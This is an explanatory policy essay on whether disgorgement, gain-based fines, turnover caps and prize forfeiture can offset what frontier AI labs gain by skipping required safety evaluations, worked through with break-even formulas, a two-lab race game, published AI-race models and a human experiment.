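# Can profit-based penalties offset the payoff from cutting safety corners in an AI race?

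## Safety rules, head starts and the ways of taking back a gain

A profit-based penalty is set according to what a violator earned by breaking a rule. Courts and regulators already use such penalties against securities fraud, price-fixing and pollution. The reasoning is that a company has no financial motive to break a rule if it expects to lose whatever it gains. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, compete to release new models first, and safety testing takes time. A lab that skips or shortens a required test may reach customers sooner and keep some of them for good. Whether a penalty can cancel that advantage depends on how large the advantage is, how likely the violation is to be discovered, and how much the law lets a court or regulator take.

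### What labs test before a release

A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer releases it or uses it internally. Testers may check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Labs do much of this work themselves, but outside groups such as the evaluation company Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute also take part. Some outside groups can only send the model prompts and read its responses, without seeing its inner workings, an arrangement that *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access.

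The length of a test limits what evaluators can find. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less, evaluators can try basic prompts and public benchmarks and catch obvious weaknesses, but they usually have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. A longer test is more likely to find hidden abilities but may delay the release. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week.

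*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists third-party evaluation among the requirements of the EU code and of the Illinois measure SB 315. The labs' own safety policies are looser. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A lab can hardly break a promise worded that way, so a penalty needs a rule that specifies what the lab must do and for how long.

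annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes such a rule. A lab could not use a powerful new model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after it had filed a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. By covering internal use, the rule addresses a complaint in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the finished model, shortly before release, come too late for dangers that arise while the lab is already using the model itself. The penalty for a developer that wrongly treats a model as exempt is still undecided.

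### What a lab gains by skipping the test

The most direct gain from skipping a safety test is the money saved, and it is probably the smallest gain. The head of one evaluation company told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder hacking test would require buying information about undisclosed software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Even dozens of these purchases would be a minor expense for a company with billions of dollars in sales.

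The head start a lab gains by breaking a safety rule is worth more than the safety costs it saves. A violation brings the release forward, so the lab can sell a product that it would otherwise still be testing. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models both advantages in an AI race. Developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost at each step, while those who ignore them avoid that cost and also move faster. A careless developer working at one and a half times the normal speed finishes a 100-step project when a careful one has completed about 67 steps.

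A head start can also improve a lab's odds of leading the market. The prize for leading is the extra value the top firm gets over what an equal competitor would earn. It is largest in a winner-take-all market, where the leader captures nearly all the value. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, considers "enormous first-mover advantages" plausible in frontier AI, including a disproportionate market share and easier access to capital, though this is a judgement about incentives, not a measurement. Investors add to the pressure. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations and faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify the price.

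Several reports suggest that competition has already reduced safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week with newer models, while OpenAI raced to stay ahead of Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Also in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without the usual safety report. Critics said this broke public commitments, and Google published a report some weeks after the launch. By July 2026, some outside testers were telling Axios that their testing time had fallen from weeks to days.

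These accounts are evidence that labs are under pressure to cut safety corners, but none of them establishes that a lab broke a law. A lab that reports late may still have run the test, and automation may let a lab run the same tests in less time. It remains unclear what penalty a binding rule would need to deter labs from cutting corners.

### How the penalties differ on one violation

A hypothetical lab with annual sales of $5 billion is legally required to give outside evaluators 20 business days with each new model. It skips the evaluation and releases a model four weeks early. The lab earns $3.2 billion in profit over the model's commercial life, but would have earned $3 billion if it had obeyed the rule. The difference, $200 million, is the counterfactual gain. Perhaps $10 million of that comes from avoided testing costs, $70 million from earlier sales, and $120 million from customers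 who signed up in those four weeks and stayed.

Disgorgement is a court or agency order to hand over the profit from a violation. A lab that made an extra $200 million by breaking a safety rule would pay that amount and keep the $3 billion it would have earned anyway. A gain-based fine also starts from the $200 million but may multiply it.

US criminal law has a well-known fine of that kind. Under section 3571 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011), the usual maximum for an organisation that commits a felony is $500,000, unless the law on the particular crime sets a higher figure. Subsection (d) lets a court impose a fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offence or twice the gross loss to other people, whichever is greater. For the invented lab, the ceiling would rise from $500,000 to at least $400 million. But the subsection covers only crimes, so it would apply to a skipped evaluation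 only where a legislature had made skipping one an offence. A court also may not use the rule where doing so would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing, an exception the Department of Justice (2024) quotes in its guidance on fines in tax cases. The $3 billion in the example is an estimate of what would have happened if the lab had waited, and a defendant could dispute it for a long time.

A harm-based penalty depends on the damage done or risked, regardless of what the violator earned. If skipping the test created a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion accident, a regulator could charge the lab the expected damage, $50 million. A turnover cap legally limits a fine to a percentage of the firm's annual sales. A cap of 2 percent would limit the lab's fine to $100 million, however the regulator calculated it. Some laws set a fixed sum, say $1 million per violation.

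The harshest option is forfeiture of the prize, which takes everything the winner gained from leading, including the part that did not come from the violation. Suppose an equal competitor would have earned $1.2 billion from its model, and the lab earned $2 billion more than that by leading. Forfeiture takes the full $2 billion.

These penalties give different results when the head start matters more. If the lab still makes a profit of $3.2 billion, but would have lost the lead and made only $1.2 billion by waiting the four weeks, its gain from the violation is ten times as large as before. Its accounts are the same in both cases.

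| Penalty | If skipping gained $200 million | If skipping gained $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Fine at twice the gain | $400 million | $4 billion |
| Harm-based penalty | $50 million | $50 million |
| Largest fine under a 2% turnover cap | $100 million | $100 million |
| Fixed sum | $1 million | $1 million |
| Forfeiture of the prize | $2 billion | $2 billion |

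Only disgorgement and the gain-based fine grow with the gain. The turnover cap grows with the company's sales, which can be a poor guide to what it stands to win. A young lab with sales of $200 million could be fined at most $4 million while competing for the same $2 billion lead.

### When a penalty makes skipping unprofitable

None of these amounts is enough to determine whether a lab would obey, because the authorities may never find the violation. Let G be the gain, F the penalty, and q the detection probability, meaning the chance that the authorities both find and punish the violation. If investigators find half of all violations and win half of the resulting cases, q is 25 percent. Assume also that the lab is risk-neutral, meaning it judges a gamble by its average result, and that its rivals' behaviour stays fixed.

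A lab that obeys earns nothing extra. A lab that skips the test earns G and pays F with probability q, so its expected extra profit is G − qF. Skipping stops being worthwhile once that figure falls to zero or below, which gives the break-even rule:

F ≥ G/q

Plain disgorgement sets the penalty F equal to the gain G. The expected extra profit is then G − qG, or (1 − q)G, which stays above zero unless detection is certain. A lab that skips safety work keeps the whole gain if it escapes detection and, if caught, is no worse off than if it had complied.

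If a lab gains $200 million and has a 25 percent chance of being caught, the penalty has to reach $800 million to offset the gain. Disgorgement alone leaves the lab an expected $150 million, a fine of twice the gain leaves $100 million, and both together leave $50 million. The largest fine under the turnover cap leaves $175 million.

The fine must be at least 1/q times the gain, where q is the share of violations that the authorities punish. That multiple is two if they punish half of all violations and ten if they punish a tenth, so a fine of twice the gain is enough only if q is at least 50 percent. If q is 25 percent, forfeiting the $2 billion prize means an expected loss of $500 million, which is more than enough to offset a gain of $200 million. But if skipping the test decided who led, the gain is the full $2 billion, and forfeiture is no stronger than disgorgement.

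Nobody has good figures for q in AI testing, and it surely differs between violations. A regulator can easily notice a missing report but would find it much harder to tell a thorough test from a hurried one. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. The company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details (Nolan, 2025), which left outsiders little to check. External evaluators could help detect violations, but they depend on the labs for access. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios.

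The reasoning behind the break-even rule comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and punishment* (1968) treated offenders as people who weigh what they expect from an offence against what they could get by other means. Governments can change that calculation through the chance of conviction or the size and form of the punishment, and each can partly substitute for the other. If better inspections raised q from 25 to 50 percent in the example, the necessary penalty would fall from $800 million to $400 million, and a fine of twice the gain would be just enough. Large multiples are attractive partly because raising the fine is often cheaper than hiring inspectors.

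Becker wanted the mix of enforcement and punishment that minimises the net loss to society, counting the offender's gain, rather than a law that makes every offence unprofitable. The break-even rule uses his account of how offenders choose, but its aim is full deterrence, which makes sense only if society wants no lab to skip the test, however much the lab would gain. The punishment also doesn't have to be a fine. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the research that followed Becker, begins with the choice between fines and imprisonment.

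### Late payment and limited funds

Legal cases take years, and a lab can use the money in the meantime. If it pays after t years and could earn a return of r per year until then, a penalty of F costs it only F/(1 + r)^t in today's money. The break-even rule becomes:

F ≥ G(1 + r)^t / q

At a return of 10 percent a year, a five-year delay multiplies the necessary penalty by about 1.61, so the hypothetical lab would have to face roughly $1.29 billion instead of $800 million. Disgorging $200 million after five years costs the lab only about $124 million in today's money. Even if detection is certain, the lab comes out about $76 million ahead, because it pays no interest on the gain in the meantime.

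A court can add interest, but at 4 percent a year the lab would hand over about $243 million, worth $151 million today, and still keep $49 million. To remove the whole gain, the court would have to charge interest at the rate the money was worth to the lab, which could be well above ordinary interest rates for a fast-growing company.

Large multiples can also exceed what a company can pay. In the version where skipping the test won the market, a 25 percent chance of detection requires a penalty of $8 billion, and the five-year delay raises it to about $12.9 billion, more than twice the lab's annual sales. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full amount it owes. Friedman applies the term to damages after an AI catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to fines. If the lab could raise at most $6 billion, a penalty of $12.9 billion would deter it no more than one of $6 billion.

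## How a penalty changes the choices of two racing labs

The break-even rule treats the gain from skipping a test as a fixed sum and assumes that rival labs don't change their behaviour. In a race, much of the gain is a better chance of winning, and that chance depends on what the other lab does. A hypothetical game between two labs shows when the rival's behaviour changes the penalty needed to offset the gain.

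### Two labs and one prize

Two equally capable labs compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses whether to run a required safety evaluation (comply) or skip it (cut), without seeing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A lab that cuts alone gets a head start and wins 80 percent of the time, leaving its rival with 20 percent. Cutting also saves 2 in testing costs. The labs are risk-neutral, and the game ignores the ordinary profit each would earn in any case.

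If its rival complies, a lab expects 0.5 × 100 = 50 from complying and 0.8 × 100 + 2 = 82 from cutting corners. If its rival cuts corners, the lab expects 0.2 × 100 = 20 from complying and 0.5 × 100 + 2 = 52 from cutting corners too. Cutting corners adds 32 in both cases, so without a penalty both labs do it, whatever each expects the other to do.

Once both labs have cut corners, their head starts cancel out. Each wins half the time, as it would have if both had complied, and gains only the 2 it saved. A court that wanted to base a penalty on the gain could mistakenly use this figure if it compared the outcome with a world in which both labs complied. A penalty based on a gain of 2 would deter neither lab. The counterfactual gain, which changes only the accused lab's behaviour, is 32, because a lab that complied alone would have fallen from 52 to 20.

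Now suppose that any lab caught cutting corners pays a fixed fine F, whether it won or lost. Cutting corners gains a lab 32 whatever its rival does, so the required fine doesn't depend on the rival's choice. By the break-even rule, the fine removes the temptation once F ≥ 32/q, where q is the detection probability. The fine must be at least 64 if q is 50 percent, and at least 128, which is more than the prize, if q is 25 percent.

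### When the penalty takes the whole prize

Suppose a court makes any winner it catches cutting corners forfeit the full prize of 100 to the state. That is more than a fine of 64, but a lab that cuts corners and loses pays nothing, because it has no prize to give up. A lab that cuts corners and wins keeps the prize with probability 1 − q.

Against a compliant rival, a lab that cuts now expects 80(1 − q) + 2. Complying is at least as good if

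50 ≥ 80(1 − q) + 2

Subtracting 2 and dividing by 80 gives 1 − q ≤ 0.60, so q has to be at least 0.40.

Against a rival that cuts, complying earns 20 and cutting earns 50(1 − q) + 2. The condition becomes

20 ≥ 50(1 − q) + 2

which gives 1 − q ≤ 0.36, so q has to be at least 0.64.

A lab's temptation to cut corners is 32 whether or not its rival does, but the expected penalty differs. A lone cutter wins 80 percent of the time, so it expects to forfeit 80q. When both labs cut, each wins half the time and expects to forfeit 50q. Forfeiture therefore deters a lab less when its rival is already cutting corners.

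| This lab | Its rival | No penalty | Winner forfeits the prize | Forfeited prize goes to a compliant rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cuts | Complies | 82 | 82 − 80q | 82 − 80q |
| Complies | Cuts | 20 | 20 | 20 + 80q |
| Cuts | Cuts | 52 | 52 − 50q | 52 − 50q |

If q lies between 0.40 and 0.64, it is stable for both labs to comply and also for both to cut corners. At q = 0.50, each lab expects 50 when both comply and would get only 42 by cutting corners alone. When both cut corners, each expects 27 and would get only 20 by complying alone. Both would be better off if they complied together, but neither gains by switching alone. The same law, enforced equally well, could therefore lead both labs to run the tests or both to skip them.

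Which outcome the labs reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a lab thinks its rival will comply with probability p, it expects 20 + 30p from complying and 52 − 50q + 30p(1 − q) from cutting. Complying is at least as good when

p ≥ (32 − 50q) / 30q

At q = 0.50, a lab complies if it thinks its rival is at least 47 percent likely to comply. At q = 0.45 it needs to be 70 percent sure, and at q = 0.60 only 11 percent. So in this range, even if the penalty stays the same, credible evidence that the rival has run its tests can persuade a lab to comply, and a credible rumour that the rival has skipped them can persuade it not to.

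A regulator could get rid of the bad outcome by also fining labs that cut corners and lose. At q = 0.50, forfeiture costs a lab 25 on average when both cut, 7 less than it gains by cutting. A fixed fine of 14 on every lab caught cutting adds the missing 7 on average.

A gain-based fine can also have the same expected value whether or not the rival cuts corners, if the court measures the gain by how much cutting raised the lab's chance of winning. A lab that cuts alone wins 80 times in 100 instead of 50, so if it wins, it owes three-eighths of its prize, or 37.5. If its rival also cuts, cutting raises its wins from 20 in 100 to 50, so if it wins, it owes 60. Multiplied by the chance of winning, each fine comes to 30, and recovering the saved cost of 2 from every violator brings the expected total to 32. The court still has to multiply these sums by 1/q. At q = 0.50, the winner of a race where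 both labs cut would owe 120 plus 4 for the saved costs, which is more than it won.

These figures depend on how much a head start improves a lab's odds. If a lab that cut corners alone always won, a lab with a compliant rival would comply only if q ≥ 0.52. If the rival cut corners, a lab would earn nothing by complying and 50(1 − q) + 2 by cutting corners too. Cutting corners would pay even if the authorities caught every violation, because the lab would still keep the 2 it saved.

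### Passing the prize to the lab that complied

Suppose instead that the court gives a forfeited prize to the rival, provided the rival complied. A lab that complies against a cutter still wins 20 percent of the time. The cutter wins the other 80 percent, and the authorities catch it with probability q, so the compliant lab gains another 80q. Complying against a cutting rival is worthwhile if

20 + 80q ≥ 50(1 − q) + 2

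At the threshold, 130q = 32, so q is about 0.25, compared with 0.64 when the state keeps the money.

When a lab's rival complies, the threshold stays at 0.40, because the rival has no prize to forfeit. If q is between 0.25 and 0.40, the stable outcome is that one lab cuts corners and the other complies in the hope of inheriting the prize. Above 0.40, both labs comply whatever they expect of each other. To ensure compliance, the authorities need to punish 40 percent of violations instead of 64 percent.

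*Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Curry and Mongrain, 2007) reaches the same conclusion for contests in general, using steroids, plagiarism and creative accounting as examples. Because the return to cheating depends on who else cheats, a contest can have several equilibria. Awarding first prize to the best competitor who did not cheat reduces both this problem and the monitoring needed for compliance.

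They also find that an enforcer can save on monitoring by checking the winner more closely than the loser, or by offering prizes to those who do not win. In the two-lab game, splitting the prize 75 to 25 would make winning worth only 50 more than losing, so the gain from cutting corners would fall from 32 to 17.

A court can't easily transfer a lead in AI the way a sports federation can give a gold medal to the runner-up. The winner's customers may not want to switch, and its researchers and reputation would stay with it. The court could instead order the winner to pay its rival, which would at least give the rival a reason to look for evidence of cut corners and report it.

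### Race models with a risk of total loss

Published models of AI races rarely include a court or a fine, but several include a chance that an unsafe winner loses everything, which has a similar effect on incentives. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the basic trade-off that later models build on. Each of n teams has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

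Two other quantities determine how much safety the teams give up. Capability ranges from 0 to μ, so when μ is low, taking risks matters more than skill. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small safety cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because the team would have won one race in n anyway and those wins are now riskier. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en). With full enmity and μ = 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving enmity in the two-team case reduces the probability of disaster to zero, which suggests that the risk can depend heavily on the gap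 between winning and losing.

In this model, information about capability makes disaster more likely. In the same two-team example, the probability of disaster rises to 67 percent whether each team learns only its own capability or both capabilities are public. This information is about who is ahead, not who obeyed a safety rule, so publishing proof of compliance could still help two labs settle on the safer outcome.

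In the step-by-step race that Han and colleagues modelled, unsafe developers, who move s times as fast as safe ones (s here stands for speed), also lose all their earnings with probability p_r. The model shows which behaviour would spread if developers copied whoever did better. If the final prize B is much larger than anything a developer earns along the way, the average payoffs per step over a race of W steps are approximately:

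- B/2W for each of two safe developers
- 0 for a safe developer facing an unsafe one
- (1 − p_r) × sB/W for an unsafe developer facing a safe one
- (1 − p_r) × sB/2W for each of two unsafe developers

Safe development tends to spread if it does better against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Adding the payoffs on each side gives B/2W > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

In the Han model, at a speed advantage of s = 1.5, the risk of losing everything has to exceed 78 percent to pass the even-odds test. In the two-lab game, the threshold is 49 percent. The Han threshold is higher because a lone unsafe developer always wins in that model, and because finishing sooner raises the developer's payoff per step.

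At s = 1.5, there is also a range of p_r in which safe and unsafe groups of developers are both stable. A safe group can resist an unsafe newcomer once p_r is above about 67 percent, but an unsafe group remains stable until p_r is close to 100 percent, because a safe developer that joins it never wins the prize.

In the model, p_r is the chance of a technical setback or disaster. It can also represent the chance that a regulator takes all of a developer's earnings, because a developer that cares only about its earnings would respond to both risks in the same way. The regulator would then have to catch more than three-quarters of unsafe winners and take everything they earned. The winner's overall chance of keeping its earnings must fall below 22 percent, so even if there is already an independent 30 percent chance of losing everything in an accident, the probability of forfeiture still has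 to be about 68 percent.

Han and colleagues also included a milder form of enforcement, in which an unsafe developer caught at any step loses its earnings for that step. This hardly matters in short races. In one setting, the prize is 10,000 and a lone unsafe developer earns 2.4 per step for about 67 steps, so it would lose only about 160 even if it were caught every time. In a race of a million steps, the earnings along the way outweigh the prize, and a high enough chance of being caught makes unsafe development rare. A penalty on current revenue is therefore a weak deterrent for a lab that thinks it is close to a decisive lead.

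These models treat every developer as equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, gave some developers many more competitors than others and found much less unsafe behaviour. Arranging developers on a regular grid, where each has the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole field by focusing on a few well-connected developers. Frontier AI has a handful of leading labs, so a result from simulated populations of 100 or more is at best a loose guide to how those labs would behave.

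### Punishment that suppresses useful risk-taking

A penalty strong enough to stop dangerous shortcuts may also stop worthwhile ones. In the Han model, two developers do better on average by both being safe only if p_r > 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent at s = 1.5. Between 33 and 78 percent, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, mutual safety earns more but unsafe behaviour tends to spread. Below 33 percent, developers as a group earn more by going fast, so unsafe development is the better outcome in the model.

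In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added developers that punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the punishers. Punishment reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, even when it was fairly inefficient. A punishment that brought both sides to a halt favoured safety throughout the zone.

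In the low-risk zone, punishment that hurt its target a lot and the punisher only a little also reduced unsafe development, although developers as a group would have earned more by allowing it. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed did not have this side effect, but in the dilemma zone it usually did no better than punishment and often did worse. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that punishment is more effective once regulators know the risk is high.

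This is a reason for caution about penalties, but welfare here means only the average payoff of the developers in the race. It excludes accidental harm to the public, and including that harm would shrink the range in which unsafe development looks useful. The punishment also takes time from the offender rather than money, so it resembles a delayed release more than a fine.

Reading p_r as forfeiture also changes the welfare calculation, because a disaster destroys the prize, while a court that confiscates it only moves the money to someone else. The 33 percent line marks where the losses from disasters outweigh the benefits of speed, so a regulator can't use it to decide how often to confiscate.

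### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) breaks down the reasons for racing. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Going faster means AI surpasses human scientists in every field sooner, but leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, a lab that reached that level of AI early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

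The model measures the pressure to race as the cumulative hazard a lab must avoid before it will accept one more month of delay. In the main scenario, this is 8.3 percent a month. Discounting, the preference for earlier profits, accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.50 points come from shared hazard, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 points. If a single rule set the pace for all three labs, it would be in their joint interest to accept a month's delay to avoid just 0.25 percent.

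A larger prize leads the labs to do much more capability research and makes catastrophe more likely. In the main scenario, the prize makes up half of the labs' combined value at the end of the race. The labs use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. When Gan cuts the prize's share to a quarter while keeping the labs' odds equally sensitive to a head start, capability research falls to 8.4 percent of computing power and the probability of catastrophe to 48.7 percent. Raising the share to three quarters pushes research to its upper limit of 95 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 81.4 percent.

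With three labs, halving the share from 0.50 to 0.25 requires cutting the prize by two-thirds, if the value each lab keeps when it survives without winning stays fixed. The prize is worth three times that value at a share of 0.50 and the same as that value at 0.25.

The model fixes safety effort at 5 percent of computing power and has no rule against going fast and no penalty. When it reduces the prize, it does so for every winner, whereas a penalty for skipping a test would reduce the prize only for labs that skipped it and were caught. Gan's result supports the idea that labs race less when there is less to win, but it is not an estimate of what a fine would do.

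Even if every lab fully complied with a testing rule, much of the race might continue. When Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, but the labs increase their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the probability is 4.1 percent. Gan uses this result to argue that the audits in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race.

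A rule's effect also depends on how many labs it covers. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three while its rivals remain free to choose, the rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would. A national penalty that deterred one lab but could not be applied to its foreign rivals might have a limited effect for a similar reason.

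Gan takes the 75 percent starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the model so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. None of the probabilities is a forecast, and the contest's importance depends on these choices. To measure that importance, Gan removes the contest from the model both before and after removing the effect of shared hazard. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common pace, or 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent.

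### How people played the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people, each playing a company, competed in a race with a risk of total loss. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. In every round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the opponent did.

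The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk, so the setback resembles a penalty that makes a winner forfeit its earnings.

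Unsafe choices remained common in all three groups, making up 64.0 percent of choices when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, the comparison they had planned in advance. They added the 10 percent group later, and its players were significantly more likely to choose unsafe development than players in either other group.

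Fernández Domingos and Han show that if players can only be always safe or always unsafe, both patterns are stable whenever the maximum risk of forfeiture is between 51.5 and 92.1 percent. Raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent stays within that range, so it need not move a pair from one pattern to the other. A regulator could mistake this for evidence that raising the risk achieves nothing. The same coordination problem appears in the two-lab game between detection probabilities of 0.40 and 0.64.

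That explanation is incomplete, because people could also respond to each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed strategies that copy the opponent's last move, their model predicted mostly unsafe play at 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent, if players reliably adopted whatever paid better. Real players did not switch in this way. The model matched their behavior best when their choices were modeled as highly random. Deterrence calculations depend on a lab working out its expected profit and acting on it, which these players did only loosely.

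The opponent's behaviour better predicted what players did. The odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled if the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. Players who were behind also made more unsafe choices than players who were ahead, which Fernández Domingos and Han attribute to a fear of falling behind. Both findings come from exploratory analysis, and the evidence on race position is weaker. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, players who were further ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead tended to make slightly more unsafe choices.

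A trailing player also has a financial reason to be unsafe, because a player who expects to lose faces no setback and still earns an extra 1.4 units per round. A lab that is behind would be in a similar position if the only penalty were that the winner forfeited its prize. It could skip tests to catch up, and would have a prize to lose only if it won. A fine that also applied to losing labs would penalize it either way, but the experiment did not test one.

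The experiment also didn't include a regulator, an investigation or any sense of having broken a rule. The setback was bad luck, and the prize was £2. Company directors who face lawsuits and public disgrace might respond more strongly to a 90 percent risk, or they might take more chances for a prize worth billions.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. In a separate check, an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. A model's choices may therefore be weak evidence of how it weighs the risk.

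The rules of the experiment also expose a weakness in penalties that grow with the amount of corner-cutting. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe opponent finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of losing it. That player's expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for being safe throughout. So always being safe is never a stable strategy in the fuller version of the game, even at the highest risk. If one skipped test can decide who leads, a penalty proportional to the number of skipped tests will be too small.

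## The case for penalties that follow the gain

Supporters of gain-based penalties would ignore how many tests a lab skipped and look at what it earned by breaking the rule.

### No profit from a wrong

The case for these penalties starts from the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Andrew Kull told a meeting of the American Law Institute (2005) that people had been saying this "for millennia". He led the drafting of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment, the main modern summary of US restitution law, which the Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2011. It isn't a statute, but courts often rely on it. The Ninth Circuit's *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sripetch* (2025), a federal appeals court ruling on a penny-stock fraud, quotes the Restatement's measure of what a conscious wrongdoer owes: "the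 net profit attributable to the underlying wrong". For a lab that skips a test, this is the counterfactual gain, meaning the extra profit it made by skipping the test.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can take a wrongdoer's profits without showing that investors lost money. Ongkaruck Sripetch, the trader in the case, argued that the SEC had to show they were worse off. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, and so did a unanimous Supreme Court in June 2026, relying on the Restatement, according to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Restitution and Restitution 3d* (2026). This matters for AI because most skipped evaluations will cause no injury, or none that the victim can prove.

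The claimant must still show that the wrongdoer interfered with a legally protected interest. An investor who buys a manipulated stock has such an interest, but it is much less clear who does when a lab skips a safety test. A legislature would probably have to give a regulator its own power to take the profit.

With that power, the regulator would not need to estimate the expected cost of a catastrophe. The harm-based penalty of $50 million in the earlier example assumed a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion accident. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the penalty should be $5 million, and if it is 1 in 100, the penalty should be $500 million. The lab's $200 million gain is also an estimate, but it starts from sales and customer records the lab already keeps.

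The penalty also grows with the gain from cutting corners, whereas a legislature that sets a fixed fine has to guess what a lead in the race will be worth years later. A lab that runs its safety tests has no unlawful gain to hand over, however profitable it becomes, but a tax on all AI profits would fall on careful and careless labs alike.

### Calls to take technology firms' profits

The Digital Citizens Alliance, an American internet-safety group, wants AI companies to "forfeit all profits generated from the period they knowingly violated rules". It also wants fines based on a percentage of global revenue that rise with repeated violations, and independent safety evaluations before release. Its evidence comes from an earlier generation of technology. Google and Facebook faced about $25 billion in fines over a decade, while their parent companies made a combined $164 billion in profit each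 year. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, the company's market value rose by $10 billion.

These figures show that the companies could afford the fines, but not that the violations were profitable. Most of the profit may have come from lawful business, and a share price can rise after a fine because investors had feared something worse.

The proposal also depends heavily on when a violation ends. If the hypothetical lab is in violation for as long as it sells the untested model, it forfeits its whole $3.2 billion profit. That is 16 times its gain from skipping the test, so skipping loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 6.25 percent. But if the violation ends when the lab completes the overdue test four weeks after release, the forfeiture might cover only the $70 million from earlier sales. The lab would keep the $120 million from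 customers who signed up in those weeks and stayed.

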